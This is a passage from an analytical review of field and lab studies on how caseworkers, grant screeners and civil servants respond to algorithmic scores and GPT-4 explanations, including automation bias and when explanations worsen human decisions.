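*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) tested whether counsellors felt surer when the SHAP list matched what they already believed. The researchers inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' ratings, using a regression to pick out the seven features that best predicted the final rating, including age, a social integration subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. They then compared cases where the list had at least four of these features with cases where it had none. For counsellors who saw no list, they used the one the software would have shown.

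Their regression implies these average confidence ratings:

| Familiar features on the list | Counsellors without the list | Counsellors with the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

From the top row to the bottom, confidence rose by 0.14 points among counsellors who saw the list and fell by 0.14 among those who did not. Wan and colleagues treat the 0.28-point difference as evidence of confirmation bias. But most of it comes from the top row, where an unfamiliar list made counsellors less confident than those who saw no list. A familiar list made them barely more confident.

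The evidence that explanations added confidence is stronger where counsellors raised the model's rating. In those cases, counsellors whose list included at least two features that typically led them to raise it were about 0.18 points more confident than colleagues without a list. Even here, the counsellors' own beliefs are uncertain, because they made all their ratings after seeing the model's.

### A degree on the list

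A second paper, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, by Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), examines accuracy. The researchers looked only at the centres without SHAP lists for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed, and found that college education was one. The model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower the ratings of college-educated candidates.

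The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high. A counsellor's final rating counts as correct if it was high and the person became long-term unemployed, or if it was medium or low and they did not. Counsellors who saw a list without college education on it were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who saw no list. When the list included college education, the gap grew by 10.4 points to 13.9.

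A second regression separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they overrode. Adding up its coefficients gives the differences between counsellors with and without the list:

| Decision on a high rating | College education on the list | Difference in correct decisions | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| Kept | Yes | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
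| Overrode | No | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Overrode | Yes | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

The biggest loss was in overrides where the list included college education. Counsellors who kept the rating in such cases felt more confident but were no more accurate.

The same coefficients suggest that the counsellors' own view of graduates had some value. Among counsellors who saw no SHAP list, overrides were 27 points more likely to be right in cases where the list would have included college education than in other cases. Among those who saw the list, the difference was only 5 points, so the explanation seems to have made a comparatively good judgement worse.

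### How a true explanation could mislead

Wan and colleagues propose a mechanism, illustrated here with an invented case. The model gives a 57-year-old graduate a high rating, and the list includes her degree. Her counsellor takes this to mean that degrees keep people out of work, although SHAP describes only the model. He believes degrees help people find work, so the entry stands out. He focuses on it and gives less thought to her age and how she left her last job. He lowers the rating to medium, and a year later she is still unemployed.

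The researchers did not test how counsellors read the list, so the causal misreading is an assumption. It is plausible because SHAP's format ("high risk, because of these six features") sounds like a statement about the jobseeker. The data give some support to the clash of beliefs, since counsellors without a list tended to lower graduates' ratings. But those counsellors may have had another reason, such as a view that graduates need less help.

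The fall in accuracy is the only part of the mechanism that the experiment measured directly. The shift of attention is an inference, although Weerts and colleagues' experiment showed that attributions can cause such a shift. The shrinking advantage in overrides is also consistent with it. Counsellors without a list presumably lowered a graduate's rating when several things in the case suggested they should, while those with a list may have lowered it because of the degree alone.

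The counsellor may simply see a reason that looks wrong and reject the recommendation, without any causal misreading or shift of attention. Explanations are supposed to make this possible, but here it apparently led to worse decisions. A reason can look wrong even when the prediction is sound. Graduates in general may find work quickly, but those the model rates high are an unusual group, and most of them probably have other problems. The degree may also have mattered little to the score. In Wan and colleagues' simplified version of the model, receiving the social integration subsidy had about nine times the weight of a college education.

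### Other explanations for the Portuguese result

The researchers randomised six job centres, with 156 counsellors between them. There are only 20 ways to assign three centres to each group, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could never give a *p*-value below 0.05, or below 0.10 if it allowed for effects in either direction. The randomisation test in the 2022 paper reshuffled individual cases instead, which can make ordinary differences between centres look like effects of the explanation.

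Wan and colleagues reply that the counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, tenure and gender, though not in monthly caseload. They add that the effect on confidence grew with the number of familiar features, which differences between centres would not easily produce. Such differences could more easily explain the accuracy result, because it depends on a single feature. If graduates near the treated centres had worse job prospects, overrides of their high ratings would be wrong more often, whatever the counsellors saw. High ratings that counsellors kept would also be right more often. The estimates for kept ratings point the other way, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter.

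Most of the year after each registration fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the counsellors' belief about graduates may have been a better guide in normal times. Wan and colleagues accept that such a belief can contain useful information that the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot know in advance whether disagreement will help or hurt.

The rating can also affect the outcome used to judge it. A person with a high rating may find work because of the help it brings, and the rating then counts as a mistake. If a counsellor overrides the rating and the person misses out on that help, they may stay unemployed as a result, and the override counts as a mistake.

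### Need and gain in Sweden

A Swedish study deals with that last problem and measures what overrides achieve, although its caseworkers saw no explanations. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service made about jobseekers who became unemployed in 2022. For each jobseeker, the caseworker chose between independent search and a programme such as coaching, training or education. An algorithm predicted the person's chance of finding work within six months and recommended programmes for those with low scores. Caseworkers saw the recommended category but not the score. (A ranked list of important features arrived only with a new algorithm in April 2023.)

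The agency aims both to help the people most at risk and to raise employment overall, and these aims can conflict. Suppose one programme place is available. Anna has a 20% chance of finding work without the programme and 25% with it, while Björn has a 50% chance without it and 70% with it. Anna is more at risk, but the programme would raise Björn's chance by more. The expected number of them who find work is 0.75 if Anna gets the place and 0.90 if Björn does. Ranking people by risk serves both aims only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work without it rises.

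Even an algorithm that predicted risk perfectly could therefore send help to the wrong people, and a good caseworker could improve on it. Caseworkers also meet jobseekers and can learn things that the algorithm's 26 inputs leave out.

Rambjer used the agency's booking system to test whether they did improve on it. Jobseekers pick a time for a remote meeting but not a caseworker, and the agency fills the slots in no systematic order. Each caseworker therefore gets a nearly random mix of jobseekers, and differences in results reflect the caseworkers' decisions. Separate contractors and units provide the help and monitor job search, so caseworkers have few other ways to influence the results.

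If help goes to the neediest, the people left to search alone should be the most employable. Rambjer compared how many of the people caseworkers left to search alone found full-time work with how many would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same share of jobseekers. Caseworkers had sent some of the algorithm's choices to programmes, so their results without help are unknown. She estimated those results from differences between caseworkers, who left between 71% and 97% of their jobseekers to search alone. Extending the trend across caseworkers to 100% shows roughly how a whole group would have done without programmes. She repeated this for the jobseekers above each cutoff in the algorithm's score.

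On this measure, the employment rate under caseworkers' assignments was 1.3 percentage points lower than under the algorithm's, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers still beat random assignment by about half a point, and the algorithm beat it by only 1.8 points.

Rambjer studied how overrides affected employment by comparing jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high or low override rates. Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations on average. Moving from no overrides to that average lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though earnings were still about 3% lower.

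Overrides thus served both aims worse than the algorithm did, but the evidence on gains is mostly short-term. Training can keep people out of work at first but improve their prospects later. Leaving out people still in a programme hardly changed the six-month result, but the data would not show benefits that take more than a year to appear.

### Whom the algorithm and the caseworkers favoured

The algorithm was not a neutral standard. It recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Rambjer calls this a bias in favour of immigrants, because a gap of about 7 percentage points remained after she adjusted for the groups' different chances of finding work. Her measure assumes that a group with half the chance of finding work should get programmes at twice the rate, which is only one possible definition of fairness.

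Caseworkers narrowed the gap between immigrants and natives, mostly by sending more natives to programmes. They assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. As override rates rose, natives' employment fell, while immigrants' employment showed no clear change. An extra programme place evidently did not always help, at least in the short run. The algorithm recommended programmes slightly more often for women than for men, but caseworkers assigned men to them more often.

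### Which overrides were worth making

The Swedish caseworkers do not seem to have deferred too much to the algorithm. Jobseekers just either side of its cutoff are almost alike, but the recommendation switches there from a programme to independent search. The caseworkers' decisions showed no corresponding jump. They were exercising the kind of independent judgement that many rules on human review intend, but on average they did worse than if they had followed the recommendation. Whether a caseworker overrides or accepts a recommendation is therefore not in itself evidence of how good their judgement is.

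Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. For each reason, Rambjer compared the later employment of the people left to search alone with the estimated average of 55.6% for all jobseekers. Employment was 23.5 percentage points above that average where the person already had some work or was about to start a job, 6.8 points above where the caseworker simply judged the person's prospects to be good, and 32 points below where the jobseeker had declined the help. Some of the other overrides followed eligibility rules, such as one that excludes members of company boards, so a poor result does not always mean that the caseworker misjudged the case.

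Caseworkers elsewhere may add more. In *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score does not capture. Rambjer objects that their study does not account for how counsellors' decisions affect the outcomes. Her own results still leave room for such information. Of the reasons for overrides that she reports, an upcoming job had the best results, and a caseworker can learn about an upcoming job in a meeting and check it.

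## Screening applications for grants and prizes

Organisations that award grants and prizes rarely find out whether their screening decisions were right, because they never learn what a rejected project would have achieved. An employment service, by contrast, can eventually find out whether a jobseeker stayed out of work. Grant and prize screeners also make judgements that no document in the file can confirm, such as whether a proposal deserves a closer look, and a language model can write a fluent reason for either decision.

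In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how a model's explanations affect human screeners. They ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that holds yearly competitions for social ventures and gives the winners money and support.

### Five criteria and three displays

MIT Solve's staff normally reject about half of all applications before outside judges see any. They apply five criteria in order and stop as soon as an application fails one:

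1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Is the solution at least at the prototype stage?
3. Does it address the challenge question?
4. Is it powered by technology?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it?

Staff told the researchers that they treat criteria 2, 3 and 4 as matters of fact (objective) and criteria 1 and 5 as matters of opinion or gut instinct (subjective). This division is debatable, because completeness sounds like a question of fact and people could easily disagree about whether a project addresses the challenge.

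The researchers drew 48 applications at random from the 531 submitted to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They ran each one through GPT-4, then a leading language model, with a separate prompt for each criterion and examples of past passes and failures. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, a short rationale and a percentage likelihood that the application met it. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a fail. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the applications, as the organisers wanted. An application with 74% on one criterion and near certainty on the other four would therefore get a recommendation to reject. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48.

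The rationales are narrative explanations, not a record of how the model worked. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates the rationale and the verdict in the same text-generation process, and that both might differ in a second run on the same application. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also cite evidence that the reasoning a model prints does not faithfully represent its computations.

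The researchers counted 72 of the 228 screeners as experts, of whom 20 were MIT Solve staff and 52 were its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156, the "community screeners", were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions. In one they saw no AI recommendations, in another they saw GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, and in the third they also saw its rationales. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. Screeners in all three conditions could open an AI-written summary of the application, so even those without recommendations had some help from AI.

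### Where the rationales made a difference

The screeners made 3,002 decisions. The 2024 draft reports these rates:

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, all applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement where GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement where GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |

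Screeners in the first column never saw GPT-4's recommendations, so their agreement with them is coincidental. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding a rationale raised it by only two more. GPT-4 was much stricter than the screeners, so agreeing with it more often meant rejecting more applications. Overall, screeners with assistance were 9 points more likely to reject an application than those without it. The increase was 11.5 points with rationales and 6.5 points with recommendations alone.

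The rationales affected screeners' decisions mainly where GPT-4 had rejected an application on subjective grounds. Screeners rejected 24% of these applications without a recommendation, 44% with a bare recommendation, and 56% when it came with a rationale. The draft's abstract highlights this last 12-point difference. Where GPT-4 had rejected an application on objective grounds, screeners rejected 59% without a recommendation and around 80% with one. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to these rejections.

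The experts were about as susceptible as the students to a well-written reason to reject, so knowing the organisation's standards apparently gave them no extra protection.

The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 48 applications were in the subjective group. Around 21 people judged each application in each condition, so the result is fairly secure for those 17 (*p* = 0.006). A different set of applications and rationales could give a different result.

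Following GPT-4 on subjective rejections may not have been a mistake. In interviews, screeners said that people often give an application the benefit of the doubt when they can find no clear reason to reject it. MIT Solve cannot send every application to its judges, so a written reason may have helped screeners be as strict as the organisation needed. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the draft for executives, calls the recommendations with rationales "particularly effective", citing as evidence that screeners were more likely to follow them. But screeners would also have been more likely to follow them if the rationales had persuaded them to accept bad recommendations.

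### Whether the decisions improved

The researchers checked whether the decisions had improved by comparing them with the opinions of experts who had assessed the applications separately. The researchers' conclusion has changed between versions of the paper.

In the 2024 draft, screeners with bare recommendations selected higher-quality applications than either of the other groups. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the version for the information-systems conference ICIS, report that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Rationales increased compliance but brought no gain in quality over bare recommendations. (The conference abstract says that AI made screeners "19% more likely" to agree with the recommendation. A working-paper abstract from the same year, which the blog Ethical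 Psychology reproduces in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), has 19 percentage points, which fits the rates in the table.)

The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". Okoone, a technology consultancy, reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that the researchers compared each decision with the verdict of four human experts, and that adding a rationale removed the improvement gained from the recommendation alone.

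The 2025 paper says that screeners with rationales did better than screeners with no recommendation, but the 2026 version reportedly says they did not. Rationales did not lead to better decisions than a bare pass or fail in any version of the paper.

The disagreement might be explained by a change in how the researchers measured quality. In a hypothetical example, six of ten applications deserve to go forward. A lenient screener passes those six and two weak ones, while a strict screener passes only four of the six. The strict screener's passed applications have a higher average quality, but each screener has made two mistakes. Rationales made screeners stricter, so they could seem to help when researchers measure the average quality of passed applications but not when they count mistakes.

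The kind of mistake also changed, which the count does not show. Wright reports that rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, which substantially increased wrongful rejections of applications that the expert panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that wrongful passes fell. Unless the judges' time is very scarce, a wrongful rejection at this stage of a competition is worse than a wrongful pass, because judges in the next round can still turn down a weak application that a screener has passed, but they never see a strong one that a screener has rejected.

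These results warrant caution. "Wrongful" here means contrary to the view of four experts, who may themselves be poor at predicting which health ventures will succeed. Wright and Okoone both describe the 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, but more than two thirds of them came from the two student groups. The recommendations came from GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023. Following the advice of a more accurate model would do less harm, though a more fluent model might make bad advice harder to resist.

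### How a rationale can take the place of checking

The time limit is one possible explanation. GPT-4's rationales were around 200 words long. If a screener saw one that long for each of the five criteria, reading them all would take about four minutes at 250 words a minute. The screener had two and a half minutes for everything, including the application. The 2024 draft found no difference in decision time between the conditions, so any time screeners spent on the rationales probably left them less time for the application.

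A coherent rationale can also leave the reader feeling that someone has already done the assessment. Wright quotes the 2026 version's term for this, an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it. In the 2025 version, the persuasiveness of the rationales and their consistency across the criteria drove agreement. Consistency is a poor guide here because one model wrote all the rationales from one application and may have misread the same passage each time, so five reasons that point the same way shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

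The difference between objective and subjective rejections fits this account. Suppose GPT-4 rejects an app for booking clinic visits because the application describes no working prototype. A screener who doubts this can search the application for a trial or a user count. But if the rationale is that the proposal lacks the depth an outside reviewer would expect, no single sentence in the application can refute it. The screener can check it only by reading the application and forming an opinion, which is the work the rationale appeared to save.

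The researchers also counted mouse clicks for everyone except MIT Solve's own staff. When GPT-4 had rejected an application on objective grounds and screeners could read the rationale, those who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. Compared with the pattern among screeners without a recommendation, each 2.7-fold increase in clicks raised the odds of passing the application by about a third. When screeners saw only the recommendation, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant. This is the best sign in the experiment that a rationale can help, by giving a sceptical screener a specific factual claim to test.

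Subjective rejections showed the opposite pattern. Among screeners who saw a recommendation without a rationale, those who clicked more were less likely to pass the application, with odds about 19% lower for each 2.7-fold increase in clicks. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners had to investigate why GPT-4 had recommended rejection and ended up agreeing, whereas screeners given a rationale relied on it and saw less need to investigate.

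This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned screeners to click more or less. Someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to look for reasons to overrule it, in which case the disagreement caused the clicks. The analysis also does not show whether the overrides were right.

Eye tracking shows more directly what people look at. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations of an AI system's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be deciding on. Yet they did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel significantly more confident. Explanations can evidently reduce checking without changing what people decide, at least when the advice gives them little reason to object.

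### Turning up the persuasion

If fluent writing persuades people, more persuasive writing should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned above a certain income or, if the person was a student, whether they would pass a course. All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

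The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o had made the same prediction under all three writing instructions, so the groups received the same advice in different words. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete, which made it harder to skip. After each case, participants learned whether their answer was right.

The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between the displays. Explanations made people follow GPT-4o's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because GPT-4o was right only about 70% of the time, this changed overall accuracy very little.

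Further analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The extreme style also included exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers off. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of subtler persuasion.

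### Evaluators who would not be persuaded

Assessors do not always defer to a language model. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studies a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits recent graduates to teach in deprived rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators grade each from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric. A total of 18 earns an invitation to an assessment day, where different assessors, who do not know the essay grades, decide who gets an offer.

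The researchers randomly divided 697 applications among three procedures. The first used human grades to select who went forward, the second used GPT-4's grades, and the third had evaluators grade with GPT-4's assistance. These evaluators entered their own grade for each essay, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final one. For half of the assisted applications, they also saw GPT-4's rationale.

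Leaving the grading to GPT-4 raised the share of applicants hired by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Evaluators who received the same grades as advice did not do significantly better than human grading alone, and they took slightly longer. Their first grades matched GPT-4's in about a third of cases. Where the grades differed, the evaluators overrode GPT-4 more than 80% of the time.

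That figure is not directly comparable with the agreement rates at MIT Solve. Screeners there could only pass or reject an application, so disagreeing meant reversing the verdict. In Ghana, any final grade for a single essay that differed from GPT-4's counted as an override. An evaluator who moved from a 2 to a 3 after seeing GPT-4's grade of 4 had taken some of the advice but still counted as overriding it. The evaluators in Ghana had also committed to a grade before seeing the advice, unlike the screeners at MIT Solve.

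Evaluators also had a particular reason to distrust GPT-4's grades. The researchers' detection software classified about 45% of the essays as written by a language model. Evaluators gave these essays higher grades at first, but became more sceptical as they read more of them, and the gap in grades halved. GPT-4 did not adjust its grades in this way, and evaluators were about 25% less likely to follow its grade when a language model had written the essay. The rubric did not tell them to penalise AI-written essays, so they were applying their own standard, much as the Portuguese counsellors did with graduates.

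GPT-4 may have been a more generous grader rather than a better judge of teachers, so the evaluators did not necessarily discard better judgements. Its grades were higher on average, and the cutoff of 18 was the same for everyone, so the automated procedure probably sent more people to the assessment day. Across the whole experiment, 189 of the 247 people who attended received an offer. At that success rate, inviting more people will produce more hires even if the essay grades are poor predictors of who can teach. The extra hires are still valuable to an organisation that leaves places empty when it runs short of good candidates, but it might have gained some of them by lowering its cutoff.

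The comparison of hiring rates also combines assisted applications with and without rationales, so it cannot show whether the rationales made evaluators more willing to accept GPT-4's grades.

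## Benefit caseworkers and civil servants given machine advice

Caseworkers apply rules to decide whether a household may deduct a medical expense, unlike assessors judging whether a health venture deserves a closer look, which is a matter of opinion. A caseworker who knows the rules should therefore be well placed to catch a machine's mistake. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with people who help low-income households in Los Angeles apply for food assistance.

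The programme is SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly known as food stamps. The 125 caseworkers worked for nonprofit organisations and had about four years' experience on average. They work with the same eligibility rules as assessors, but government staff decide the applications. They also help clients with many other benefits, which makes it hard to become an expert in any one.

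The researchers had GPT-4 turn government records of common mistakes by SNAP agencies, such as leaving out a source of income, into multiple-choice questions with four or five options. Quality-control auditors then revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. The final bank had 770 questions, of which 89 appeared in the experiment. Each caseworker answered 45, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or other outside help.

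A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions with language models so they could control which were wrong. They picked the most helpful correct suggestion for every question, and also the most plausible wrong one for 35 of them. The number of wrong suggestions a caseworker saw ranged from 0 to 21, which simulated ten chatbots with accuracies from 100% down to 53%.

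The researchers asked the language models for a rationale with each answer, and no group of caseworkers saw answers without one. The results therefore show the combined effect of the advice and its rationale.

### A question about medical travel

In one question, the caseworker has to say whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A card gives the client's age, gender, citizenship, employment and disability status. The deduction is valid if the client is 60 or over and receives disability or retirement benefits. It is not valid if the client is under 60 and not legally disabled, because such clients cannot deduct medical expenses.

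A wrong suggestion could state the rule for one of these clients accurately but apply it to the other, and nothing in the wording would show the mistake. To notice it, the caseworker would have to remember that the answer depends on age and disability, and then look back at the card.

Four questions on each test depended on the client's details in this way. Caseworkers got 33% of them right on their own, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Random guessing would have got 20% to 25% right, so the wrong suggestions must have led caseworkers to the wrong option.

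### When a chatbot is accurate enough to help

Over the whole test, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 49% of the time. Those with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57%. The score rose to 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and to 76% with those that were at least 96% accurate. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because caseworkers often did not know the answers to these hard questions.

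The average does not show the large loss on questions that caseworkers could answer for themselves. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion. They graded difficulty by how well the control group did.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
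|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column follows from the other three. Let *a* be a caseworker's accuracy alone, *c* their accuracy with a correct suggestion and *w* their accuracy with a wrong one. A chatbot that is right with probability *p* helps if

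$$pc+(1-p)w>a,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

For easy questions this is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. On a hard question there is little to lose, and a chatbot that is right one time in five is already worth having. (The calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to a suggestion in the same way however accurate the chatbot is overall.)

Nava's real chatbot, which inspired the experiment, answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% when the researchers rewrote them as open-ended questions. Those figures are close to the break-even point for easy questions, although the chatbot may well make fewer mistakes on those. An agency that tested only the chatbot, or only its staff's average score, would not notice if the chatbot was making staff worse at the questions they know best.

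The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, so they are rough. The experiment probably also exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions, since the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers and caseworkers could not look up the rule, although nearly half of them use Google more than once a day at work. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check, but leaving them out changed the results very little.

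### Too much reliance and too little

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they did not agree significantly more often with good chatbots than with poor ones. Those who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Years of experience made little difference to how well the caseworkers did.

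As a result, the caseworkers followed many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones. On average, they thought 76% of the suggestions were correct, when about 86% were. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their scores stopped keeping pace with the chatbot's accuracy once it passed about 80%, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

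Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct suggestions a much larger problem than misleading wrong ones, and by number of mistakes they are right. At the rates in the bottom row of the table, caseworkers with a 90% accurate chatbot would get about 24 questions in every 100 wrong despite a correct suggestion, and only about 2 wrong because of an incorrect one. But they would presumably have missed most of those 24 without the chatbot too, whereas in the other 2 cases the client would have had correct advice without it.

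The researchers propose showing the exact policy passage behind each suggestion, as Nava's real chatbot does. For the medical travel question, a caseworker could then read the age and disability conditions and compare them with the card. The researchers are now testing whether these citations improve accuracy. Earlier work found that citations raise people's trust in an answer, but that added trust would help only if people also read the citations.

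### Algorithms and consultants in the Netherlands

A caseworker who follows a chatbot's bad advice might have followed a colleague's bad advice just as readily. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer to machines in particular by comparing responses to the same advice from an algorithm and from human experts.

In three Dutch experiments, participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

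The researchers made the score and the written evaluations conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so a participant who dismissed that teacher was following the score over the written evaluations.

| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
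| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. Citizens are a reasonable choice for this task because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The civil servants were significantly *less* likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm.

In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whoever had produced the score. They preferred a few sentences about a teacher's work to an unexplained number. The task has no right answer, so this may not have been a mistake, though a score that really was 95% accurate might have been the better guide. The experiments therefore measure how much people defer to a score, not whether their decisions are wrong, and they do not show how people would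 treat a score that came with an explanation.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

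In the second experiment, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This is weak evidence, because the *p*-value is 0.042 on a one-sided test, which covers only a difference in the predicted direction, and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. There was no sign that an algorithm widened the gap. It was larger when the score came from consultants, though not significantly.

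The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary prejudice. The teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score, so a participant biased against her might have dismissed her whatever her score was.

The pattern reversed among civil servants, who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one, a significant difference on a two-sided test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to timing, because the survey went out weeks after the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

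The scandal could plausibly explain both results from the third experiment, but the study cannot confirm this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the 498 civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a consultant's (6.9% compared with 8.8%). But the difference was still in the same direction, and a real effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. Participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think it more likely that the scandal had really changed how civil servants judged such cases.

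### Why the American and Dutch results are compatible

The SNAP caseworkers followed a chatbot's wrong advice on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, while the Dutch participants trusted an algorithm no more than a human consultant. These findings are compatible because Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine with a human adviser.

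Suppose that 75 of 100 caseworkers would answer a question correctly on their own, but only 30 would after a wrong suggestion, whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague. A researcher who compared the chatbot with no advice would find that the bad advice led to 45 fewer right answers. Comparing the chatbot with the colleague would show no difference, because the caseworkers did not favour advice from a machine.

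Alon-Barkat and Busuioc correctly argue that a human adviser is the right comparison for isolating the effect of an algorithm. But an agency deciding whether to give its staff a chatbot is usually choosing between the chatbot and no adviser, so the SNAP comparison is more useful for that decision.

The two groups also had different grounds for resisting the advice. The Dutch participants had a contrary evaluation next to the score, while the caseworkers had only their memory of the rules.

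Following a wrong suggestion does not prove automation bias, because the advice may have deserved the weight it got. Someone who is right half the time should usually follow a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, even though it will sometimes mislead them. The clearer sign of a problem in the SNAP experiment is that caseworkers did not adjust to a chatbot that was often wrong.

Other comparisons of machine and human advisers give mixed results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025. In a 2024 experiment, 319 people played a game about financial cooperation and relied more on advice labelled as AI than on advice from a human expert, even when the AI-labelled advice contradicted other information they had. In a 2021 experiment, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when they thought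 it came from an AI system, but relied on it anyway.

### What makes people more likely to follow bad advice

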